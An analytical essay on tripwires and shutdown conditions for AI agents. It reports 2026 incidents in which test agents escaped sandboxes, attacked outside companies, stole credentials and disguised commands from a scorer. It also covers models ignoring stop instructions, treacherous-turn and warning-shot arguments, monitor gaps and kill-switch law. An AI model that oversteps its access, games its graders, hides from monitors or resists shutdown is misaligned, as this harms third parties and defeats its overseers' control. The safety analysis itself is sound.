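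OpenAI runs such tests without many of the safeguards on its public products because it wants to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI states in its technical report that the production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. This claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence for them varies.

The weakest evidence is about the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI found that these classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym. That is almost certainly true, but the classifiers would probably also have flagged an agent that attacked only its assigned target. They are a version of the port-sweep trip, and OpenAI had switched them off because the test could not run with them on.

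The evidence is better for auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which judges one action at a time. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That result is useful, but auto-review's value as a trip also depends on how often it would have flagged legitimate attacks in the same test, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

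OpenAI also found that its production instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. These measures are preventive and don't depend on a trip. If the number of attackers had fallen a hundredfold, there would have been seven instead of 700. Seven agents would have struggled to do as much, since Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. But one agent started the main message board, so even a few could have caused some of the harm.

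The most important claim is that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI already monitored much of its internal coding and many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that the group was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join.

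However, OpenAI tested this claim on an incident it had already studied. During the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitors may do less well on an unfamiliar case. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their own evidence also has limits, as they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them.

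The researchers also found that agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. This makes command records less trustworthy. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both findings may be right, since a log can accurately record the command an agent sent while the machine runs something else. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same defect. A company would therefore want a record of what the machine did as well as what the agent asked it to do.

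OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that hide from people.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's plan now comes much closer to a trip. It requires monitoring the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and tests in which they use tools. For models in the class of Astra, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

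Under the last rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. "It's a hacking test" should no longer be enough, because it doesn't show that the alert is false.

The events of 19 July show how much the time limits could matter.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the new limits would require |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | The security tool raised an alert | The clock starts |
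| 12:33 p.m. | | Staff have received the notification |
| 1:03 p.m. | | Staff have shown that the alert is false, or paused the runs |
| 2:43 p.m. | Agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets | |
| 3:59 p.m. | Agents took control of the machine underneath the package server | |
| 5:37 p.m. | Responders began stopping the runs | |

A pause at 1:03 would have come 100 minutes before the secrets were stolen, according to OpenAI's timeline. They included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the kind of tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but the slow response gave the agents a chance to interfere with the detector. Premise 4 can therefore depend on premise 6.

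Meeting the limits may be difficult. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a separate case in which an agent reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nearly all the delay came after that, as the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end a test if the people paged don't respond quickly, which would make an unanswered alarm a trip condition. In the long term, OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It is also building tools that can halt every run of a given test or kind of agent, and adding decoys that alert staff when an agent touches them.

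The plan is less specific about what counts as severe. OpenAI is developing triggers for attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another company's security. These are sensible choices, since all three happened before or during the intrusion. But OpenAI's report doesn't give the setpoints. Staff will need to know, for example, whether to stop a run after one message between agents or after a thousand.

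A trip also needs a signal from every run it is supposed to protect. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the company's system as it stood on 21 July. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the system could monitor nearly all internal coding agents but a smaller share of other agents, and at first it could not monitor any reinforcement learning runs.

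OpenAI has since made a boundary trip easier to design. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) described stronger containment, including offline environments for training and testing. If a run has no legitimate path to the internet, even one successful connection is evidence of a fault or an escape.

### Four boundaries that were never closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic disclosed four between July and September 2026. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

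| What Claude did | Model | When Anthropic found it | What a boundary check would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Internet contact by about action 30 of 1,881 |
| Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Claude Opus 4.7 | July 2026 | Connections to the company's real systems |
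| Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | An internal research model | July 2026 | Thousands of outside connections |
| Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | An early Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | Connections to those systems |

The delays were much longer than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. So the evidence had been available for up to three months before anyone looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

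The fourth incident happened in January, but the July review missed it. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, at least six months after the incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. The scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every harmful run, far too many for it to serve as a trip condition. A web address in a transcript shows only that an agent read or wrote it, whereas a firewall records actual connections, and no connections were expected in these tests.

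In the Mythos 5 case, a boundary check would have left a lot of time to intervene. The model reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package around action 1,400. Hundreds of the actions in between were attempts to get an email address and a phone number. The public software registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew it existed.

Anthropic could have found the fault without running a model, by having a technician or a short script try to open an outside website from the test machine before each test. This ordinary proof test would have failed immediately. The same check would have passed at OpenAI, because its sandboxes had no direct connection and the agents had to find an indirect one. OpenAI therefore needed a sensor that kept working throughout the run.

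Network records have another advantage over reasoning here, because a firewall doesn't read the agent's explanation and so can't be misled by it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that examine reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. The monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic says that a separate set, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably catches such behaviour.

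Once a boundary check fires, the gentlest response is to tell the agent. Anthropic tried this by rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with small changes. When the model was told plainly that a host was live on the public internet, it stopped uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. In another experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A warning could be worth sending, but software should also close the connection.

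Relying on the agent to notice would be riskier still. The internal research model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually continued the attack.

A boundary check is much less useful when an agent's task includes internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this was the case in AISI's test of Mythos 5. On 13 May, during a training run that also allowed web access, one of OpenAI's own agents was looking for a missing file and used a stranger's Hugging Face access key that somebody had left exposed online. The rules allowed the connection to Hugging Face, so a trip would have had to detect that the agent had no right to use the key.

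## Hazards that give no warning

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left evidence for weeks, and OpenAI's main difficulty was acting on it. Other hazards may leave no evidence until the harm is done. The first three premises together suggest the strong claim that a shutdown works only against hazards with a measurable precursor.

A stop can still be useful after the harm has begun, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. If an agent is wrongly deleting 10,000 files at ten a second, the job takes almost 17 minutes, and stopping it after two minutes saves 88% of the files. The claim is harder to dispute when the harm is complete as soon as it starts, or when nobody can tell that it has started.

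### Where the warning goes missing

Some actions do all their damage at once. If the file-clearing agent emails the customer list to a stranger, stopping the agent afterwards can't bring the list back. The program can hold the email until a monitor has checked it. This gives one step of warning, but its usefulness depends on how well the monitor judges a single message. If the attachment has a dull name and the stranger's address resembles a supplier's, the email looks like the agent's other emails.

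Harm can also come in pieces that are each too small to notice. Suppose a trip fires when any agent reads more than 100 customer records in a night. A thousand copies of an agent could read 50 records each, or 50,000 in total, without setting it off. This hazard has a precursor, since the total passes 100 as soon as a third copy starts reading, but nobody is measuring the total. The company lacks a detector it needs, as the Grovepark Mills factory did.

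Evidence of a hazard is harder to piece together when it is split among several companies. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on whether disasters would prompt governments to act, points out that someone using AI to design a pathogen could spread the work over several accounts and models, which would make it hard to trace even afterwards.

Damage that appears long after the act is a different problem, because the agent's run may have ended and left nothing to stop. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's backup script and accidentally leaves out one database. The script reports success every night until a disk fails a year later, and the company discovers that it has no copy of the database. A trial restore on the morning after the change would have revealed the mistake. That restore tests the agent's work, and watching the agent, however closely, would not replace it.

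### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the hardest case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, driverless trucks and military drones cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a sandbox. Its behavior improves as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

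An agent behaves the same whether its cooperation is sincere or temporary, so its behaviour fails the fourth test of a precursor until it stops cooperating. Its internal activity might pass the test if a probe could detect a plan to stop cooperating later.

Bostrom also gives a version in which even a perfect probe would find nothing for a long time. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until it has this idea, it has no secret plan and is deceiving nobody, so there is no precursor to detect. Once it has the idea, the AI may hide it until the AI is too strong to stop.

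The experimental evidence is largely inconclusive. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI, tried to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments whose rewards favoured one. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), none arose from ordinary training, though the team could easily implant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by having the agent imitate examples. The experiments therefore show that a trained system can contain such behaviour, but not whether training would produce it in a far more capable system, because these agents may have been too simple to develop the strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear whether cases of present chatbots threatening their users foreshadow anything worse.

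One response is to create a warning sign where none existed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal companies that would let AI agents own assets, so that courts could notice when an agent was gathering resources and confiscate them. This might work on agents that find the legal route more convenient. But an agent planning a treacherous turn could use its company honestly for years, and the paper acknowledges that the proposal would not solve the whole problem.

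### Would weaker systems give warning first?

Even if the dangerous system gives no warning, earlier systems might. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses "warning shots", in which comparatively weak AI systems try to gain power against their developers' intentions and people notice and correct them. Unlike a precursor, which is a reason to stop the present run, a warning shot is a reason to worry about the next model, and people may take months or years to act on it.

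Weak AI systems are likely to supply warning shots because they are bad at predicting when they will be caught. Carlsmith argues that more capable systems may supply fewer, because they can better work out what their developers are looking for and which attempts would fail. They should therefore be caught less often, whether or not their aims have improved. Developers might then believe that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence. Training could add to the confusion, since penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers detect.

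Suppose one model tries to exceed its permissions 100 times a month and its developer detects 90 of the attempts. The next model tries just as often, but the developer detects only 30. If the developer assumes that it still detects 90%, it will estimate about 33 attempts and report a fall of two-thirds. Planted cases could reveal only part of the decline in detection, because they can't reproduce an agent's own choice of when to act.

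Carlsmith adds that the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short or might not happen at all. The understanding an AI needs to recognise the advantages of money and computing power may be close to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught. This argument assumes that other things stay equal, and Carlsmith acknowledges that detection may improve too. So far, though, Taylor and colleagues have found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

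There are several reasons to think warning shots are more likely than this suggests. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem "well before the point where it's catastrophic", and hopes they would then stop building systems that keep failing. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that because companies now replace and retrain models often, a model that expects to lose its present aims may have to act before it is ready. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that is excellent at hacking may badly misjudge its chances of success. The essay acknowledges that a model confident of passing its aims on to its successors could wait instead.

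Having many agents might also provide a warning. If a thousand independent agents were each waiting for a good moment to act, the first to move would probably be one that had greatly overestimated its chances, and its failure would alert everyone. But copies of the same model aren't independent, so they may all make the same estimate and wait for the same moment, much as transmitters with a shared fault fail together.

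The July 2026 incident partly supports the objectors. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called it a warning shot, and the agents were highly capable. But they were trying to cheat on a test and made little effort to hide from people. They had no obvious reason to wait, whereas Carlsmith's argument is about agents that gain by waiting.

People also have to respond to a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what an event would need to prompt effective action, including a sudden and shocking harm that people blame on AI while there is still time to respond. A pandemic would be shocking enough, but investigators might never establish that AI helped cause it, and governments might respond by investing in AI for medicine. The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Carlsmith similarly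 compares the problem with climate change, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July 2026 comes close to that description, but the detailed investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic published later don't fit it. A company should take a warning shot seriously, but it shouldn't conclude much from a month without one.

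### Waiting for a sign of safety

If a hazard may give no warning, a designer can make the system stop when a sign of safety disappears. Railways have done this for more than a century. Perez notes that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate railroads as early as 1893. In the automatic air brake, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If a coupling breaks and the pipe comes apart, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, without any instrument having to detect the break.

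Four common devices work on this principle:

| Device | Sign of safety | What happens without the sign | How the sign can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man's pedal on a train | The driver's foot holds the pedal down | The brakes come on | An unconscious driver's leg rests on the pedal |
| Watchdog timer in a computer | The program resets the timer every second | The timer restarts the computer or stops the machine | One routine keeps resetting the timer after the rest of the program has frozen |
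| De-energize-to-trip wiring | Current flows round the circuit | A spring closes the valve | A stray wire supplies current past an open switch |
| Permissive on a furnace burner | Air has cleared the furnace of unburnt gas | The burner can't light | The sensor confirms that the fan is on, but a closed damper blocks the air |

A permissive blocks a step from starting, whereas the other three stop something already running. All four rely on a measured condition, so they can respond to causes nobody has listed. A dead-man's pedal, for example, responds the same way whether the driver has fainted or left the cab. But each protects only against hazards that affect the condition it measures.

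In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal down, so the brakes did not come on. The train took a curve at about twice the permitted speed and derailed, killing the driver and six passengers. The pedal's designers had treated force on it as a sign of an alert driver. Some trains instead sound a warning at intervals and brake unless the driver presses a button, but a tired driver can press it out of habit.

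For the agent that clears out old files, the program could block every command until the monitor has sent a fresh all-clear. If the monitor lost its connection to the command log, which is one of the faults that planted cases are meant to find, it would send no all-clear, so the agent would stop at once and somebody would look into it. If ExploitGym had needed such a signal from OpenAI's reasoning monitor, the test couldn't have run while that monitor was off. However, this design would cause more false trips, because every interruption to the monitor would stop the agent.

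The all-clear gives little assurance if the agent can write it. The monitor can also misjudge a command and issue a mistaken all-clear, which looks the same as a correct one.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a "built-in guard," similar to a permissive, that activates an AI component only under predefined conditions, such as when it is being used as its designers intended. A company might let an agent delete data only if the backup server confirms that it has made a copy and restored it successfully within the past day. Asking the agent instead would repeat the mistake made with the lamp at Three Mile Island. No permissive would prevent a treacherous turn, because an agent waiting for its chance to misbehave can produce every sign of safety that a well-behaved agent does.

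### Protection that needs no detection

Chemical engineers can reduce the danger from hazards they can't detect by keeping less hazardous material. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant stored tens of tonnes of this toxic liquid, although it was only an intermediate used to make the pesticide. If the plant had made the chemical as it was needed, there would have been far less to leak, whether or not anyone noticed the leak in time.

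This is one kind of inherently safer design. A related protection is passive containment, such as a wall around a storage tank that holds a spill without a sensor or a power supply. A hard limit can be as simple as a feed pipe too narrow to supply more gas than the vessel's relief valve can release. These protections have no probability of failure on demand in the usual sense, but they can still fail. At Buncefield, the walls around the tanks leaked, and fuel and firefighting water escaped from the site.

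*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that have escaped human control. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outsmart such a system if they build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. One example is a robot whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation. The framework also recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, and recommends that people escalate in stages against an AI that resists.

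Detection is outside the framework's scope, and Gruetzemacher says the response should work even when detection works poorly. That is reasonable for the built-in limits, but it can't be right for the circuit breakers, which need a detected signal to trigger them. A stock exchange, for example, halts trading because it has measured a fall in prices.

The agent that clears out old files could have four limits of this kind:

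| Limit | Setting | What it prevents, even if nobody notices anything |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can delete files only in the archive folder | Damage to the backups or any other folder |
| Delayed execution | Deleted files stay recoverable for seven days | Permanent loss within the first week |
| Expiring credentials | Each night's key works for eight hours | Use of a leaked key the next day |
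| Spending cap | The agent's account holds $20 a night | A bill above $20 |

Suppose an employee has put 400 current contracts in the archive folder by mistake, and the agent deletes them at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The monitor allows the commands because deleting files from that folder is the agent's job. A colleague looks for one of the contracts at 9 a.m. on Monday, 56 hours later. The delay has extended the process safety time, which here is the time between the command and the loss, from less than a second to 168 hours, so the company still has 112 hours to restore the files.

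The delay gives every form of detection more time to work. If there is a 40% chance each day that someone notices the missing contracts, the chance that nobody has noticed is 60% after one day and about 3% after seven. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. A contract that someone opens once a year will probably be permanently deleted before anyone misses it, so the company might keep rarely used files for longer.

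The agent must not be able to shorten the delay. A separate service should empty the holding area, using a key the agent never has. Other actions allow shorter delays. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would let a slower but better monitor read them, and suppliers could probably wait a day for a payment. An agent defending a network against an attack couldn't wait at all.

The other limits also depend on how they are implemented. A spending cap that relies on the provider's meter is really a trip. If the meter runs three hours late, an agent spending $50 an hour will overshoot the cap by $150. A prepaid balance avoids this lag because the agent has nothing left to spend once the balance runs out. Expiring credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but they do little about an agent that misbehaves every night if a scheduler renews the key every evening without checking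 anything.

An agent with narrow permissions can do less work. These limits also work only if they have no gaps. OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents got around this hard limit through the package server. A company that relies on a limit therefore still wants a sensor that shows when something has crossed it.

### Chips that need permission to run

A more ambitious version of the expiring credential would be built into AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it has an unused allowance.

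The allowance is zero when the chip is switched on, and each operation uses up one unit of whatever is later added. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has authority over the chip. If that authority approves, it returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. An old licence won't work, because each request contains a new number.

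Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering impractical, since a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion. Identical blocks would share any design flaw, so Petrie recommends several designs, including one without cryptography.

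The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. If built, it looks promising against theft on that scale. New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that hardware enforcement "remains largely theoretical". A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips.

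The design is incomplete as protection against a dangerous agent running on properly licensed chips. Petrie leaves open how the authority would decide whether to issue a licence, so the switch has no trip condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the same gap among its open questions about an off switch, along with who should control the switch and how to prevent a misaligned AI from using it against others.

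The licence period also sets the response time. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt everyone's chips. If a licence lasts 48 hours and the authority decides at a random moment not to renew it, the chips will run for another 24 hours on average. The July agents took only 44 hours to get from their first outside victim to Hugging Face. A shorter licence would stop an agent sooner but would also cause more false trips when the network fails.

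### An AI that is trying to be shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts instead with the agent's motives. Most goals give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve them afterwards. Conitzer discusses making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its second choice. The AI does the work only while it is too weak to shut itself down, so one that becomes dangerously capable shuts itself down.

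The arrangement needs two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get through it and reach the button. For example, the developers could set up a public web page, tell the AI about it and end the AI's run at the first visit. An AI that gained free access to the internet could then get the shutdown it most wanted just by visiting the page. Puzzles about other people's thoughts could serve as a similar test for skill at manipulation.

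This design is closer to a relief valve than to a transmitter, because the rising hazard opens the valve directly. It is also one of the few designs aimed at the treacherous turn, since the AI would try to set off the tripwire rather than avoid it.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true to prove that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI this way. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there must be a lesser combination for which all of the following hold:

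- **(a)** It is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and so is anything above it.
- **(b)** Developers test an AI between the lesser and the dangerous level before they try anything stronger.
- **(c)** That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- **(d)** Developers then stop building stronger AI.

If somebody had created a dangerous AI, then by (b) they would already have tested one that was able to open the inner sandbox but not yet dangerous. That earlier AI would have shut itself down, by (a) and (c), and they would have stopped there, by (d), so they would never have created the dangerous one. This depends heavily on (b). Suppose ability is measured on a single scale, where the inner sandbox opens at 60 and danger begins at 100. Developers who test a model at 50 and then one at 80 get the warning, but those who go from 50 straight to 110 get none, because they skip the range between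 60 and 100.

Conitzer acknowledges difficulties with the other assumptions. Assumption (a) requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability. Assumption (d) requires them to resist strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would be tempting after an expensive model had switched itself off. An AI might also become essential to society before it found the way out, so ideally it should solve the puzzles immediately or never.

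Assumption (c) is the most doubtful. An AI might first gather resources to make sure its shutdown succeeded, or create other AI systems to check. Even a sincere wish to be shut down can therefore be dangerous. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the usual, stricter requirement that an agent should neither block its shutdown nor force it. Training may also fail to instil the goal. Conitzer notes that a model trained to finish every task might put off the shutdown until it had done the work, and some current models already keep working after a genuine request to stop. If an AI had secretly kept some other goal, it would have no reason to press the button.

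That last possibility brings back the problem the design was meant to solve, though the problem may be smaller, since "press this button" is a simpler aim to teach than good behaviour in general. Conitzer presents the idea as a failsafe to add to other methods and warns against false confidence in it.

The claim about precursors therefore holds only in a weaker form. A shutdown can prevent only the harm that would occur after a measurable change, either the appearance of a sign of danger or the loss of a sign of safety. It fails if the hazard can keep that sign looking normal. People have to limit the rest of the harm in advance by restricting what the agent can reach and keeping its actions reversible for longer.

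## Triggers written into laws and company policies

A law can require a company to install an off switch without specifying when to use it. If a rule does name a condition, the rule's usefulness depends on how early that condition would appear. An early sign, like the gas in the Glasgow basement, appears when a shutdown could still prevent the harm, but a late sign appears only once the system is out of control. In some rules, the condition is the harm itself, such as a number of deaths.

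Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include safety components of gas and water networks and software that ranks job applicants. The article does not specify any reading or event that should trigger a stop.

Article 26(5) sets a loose condition for suspending a system. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must suspend it if there is "reason to consider" that it may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty could begin at an early sign, before anyone is harmed. But the article doesn't specify how much evidence counts as a reason. If two gas companies use the same software to control pressure and both see it open a valve that should have stayed shut, one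 might suspend the software that afternoon while the other orders a review, and both could probably defend their decision. Perez adds that the article also doesn't specify the conditions for restarting the system.

One fair defense of Article 26(5) is that no legislature can choose one setpoint for both recruitment software and gas networks. IEC 61511 doesn't specify a pressure either, but it requires engineers to derive each trip from an assessment of the plant's hazards, so the limit and the reason for it are written down before the plant starts up. The EU's two stop provisions don't require that. The supplier's instructions could fill the gap, since deployers must monitor the system according to them, but the quality of the trigger would then depend on those instructions.

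### Conditions in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that is not yet law, is much more specific. It covers only the largest systems, and only if the computing power used to develop them would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these after a "covered incident", which the bill defines with a list of events.

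| Event in the bill | Kind of sign | Who could measure it, and when | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gets unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model | Early | The company, from login records, at the moment of access | Small, if permissions are clear |
| It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation | Early | The company, by comparing the settings with an approved copy | Whether somebody's instructions implied permission |
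| It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | Early if the attempt fails | The company, perhaps, from written reasoning or internal activity | Whether leaving something out was concealment |
| It disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context" | Usually late | The operator, once the action has run | Which contexts are high-stakes |
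| It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down | Late | The company, after it has tried to stop the system | Whether carrying on counts as interference |
| Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | The harm itself | Investigators and insurers, days to years afterwards | Whether the AI caused it |

The last row is the easiest to compare with the industrial record. The Grovepark Mills explosion killed nine people, one short of the row's threshold for deaths, and the release at La Porte killed four. A trip condition that neither death toll would meet is strange, but it makes more sense as a limit on government power, since a Secretary who could shut down a major company's product after any injury would have a great deal of power over the industry.

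The damage threshold has a similar delay. Suppose a fault in an agent costs 10,000 businesses $500 a day each. The total reaches $100 million on the twentieth day, and somebody has to collect figures from thousands of businesses to find that out. An order would still prevent the losses from the twenty-first day onwards, but the threshold does nothing to limit harm that happens all at once.

The concealment trigger has a different problem, because it can respond only when concealment fails. A department counting incidents could therefore mistake better hiding for better behaviour, as Carlsmith warned developers might. Every event in the table must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. This excludes concealment during tests, when a model would have the most reason to conceal a capability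 because the result may decide whether its developer releases it.

Even a detected case could be hard to settle. Suppose an agent deletes the backups without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The department might call this concealment of an intention. The company could answer that the decision was simple enough for the model to make without writing it down, which is possible with recent models. The bill includes no test for telling the two apart, and researchers who study models' reasoning don't have a reliable one.

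Resistance to shutdown is much easier to measure. The company sends the instruction and sees what happens. However, somebody must already have decided to stop the system, so resistance can justify a stronger attempt but can't prompt the first one. The number of incidents also depends on the wording. In most of the failures that Biyani and colleagues recorded in the ShutdownMod tests without a signature check, the agent silently carried on. If that counts as interference, and a company's customers send 1,000 stop instructions a day, a failure rate of 1% would give ten covered incidents a day. If only active sabotage counts, an agent could ignore every instruction without causing a covered incident.

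The widest trigger is the "loss-of-control scenario", which includes the weights, safety restrictions and high-stakes contexts in the table. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. The bill's definition is broader and covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if the goal isn't risky. A coding agent that edits a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably meets that definition, and such agents are common. Trivial cases are unlikely to lead to a shutdown, because the Secretary doesn't have to respond to each incident and any order must be proportionate, but they could still generate more reports than the department can handle.

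Unauthorised access to weights best meets the standards for a usable precursor among these conditions. It is a plausible step towards an agent running copies of itself elsewhere, a file server can record it exactly, and few ordinary tasks require it. It also comes before most of the harm that a stolen copy could do. But the company would have to respond very quickly, because there may be little time between the first access and the end of the copying.

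### An order that follows the incident

The emergency power begins only when the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred". That may still be early enough for the early signs, because an incident may be harmless in itself. For example, an agent that has just loosened its own safety restrictions may not have used its new freedom yet. The delay comes from reporting, since a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to tell the department. In July, OpenAI's agents took 44 hours to get from their first outside victim to Hugging Face, so a company could meet the deadline and still report the whole intrusion after it had ended.

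The bill also contains an earlier trigger. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated system that applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The system could begin by slowing the model down or moving customers to an older version, which is closer to a plant's sequence of alarm, trip and relief valve. But the bill doesn't tie "credible risk" to any measurement, and the Secretary could decide not to require the system.

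The bill requires companies to maintain a way to shut down their agents, but it doesn't require them to monitor those agents. A company that monitors carefully will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that barely monitors. This incentive probably wouldn't make most large developers switch off existing monitors, because they also want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, but it might make them slower to build better ones. The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism before it is needed, unless the department's rules add this. The audit it provides for takes place after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order. Under the same rules, the operators at Buncefield could have learned that the red button wasn't connected only when the tank was already overflowing.

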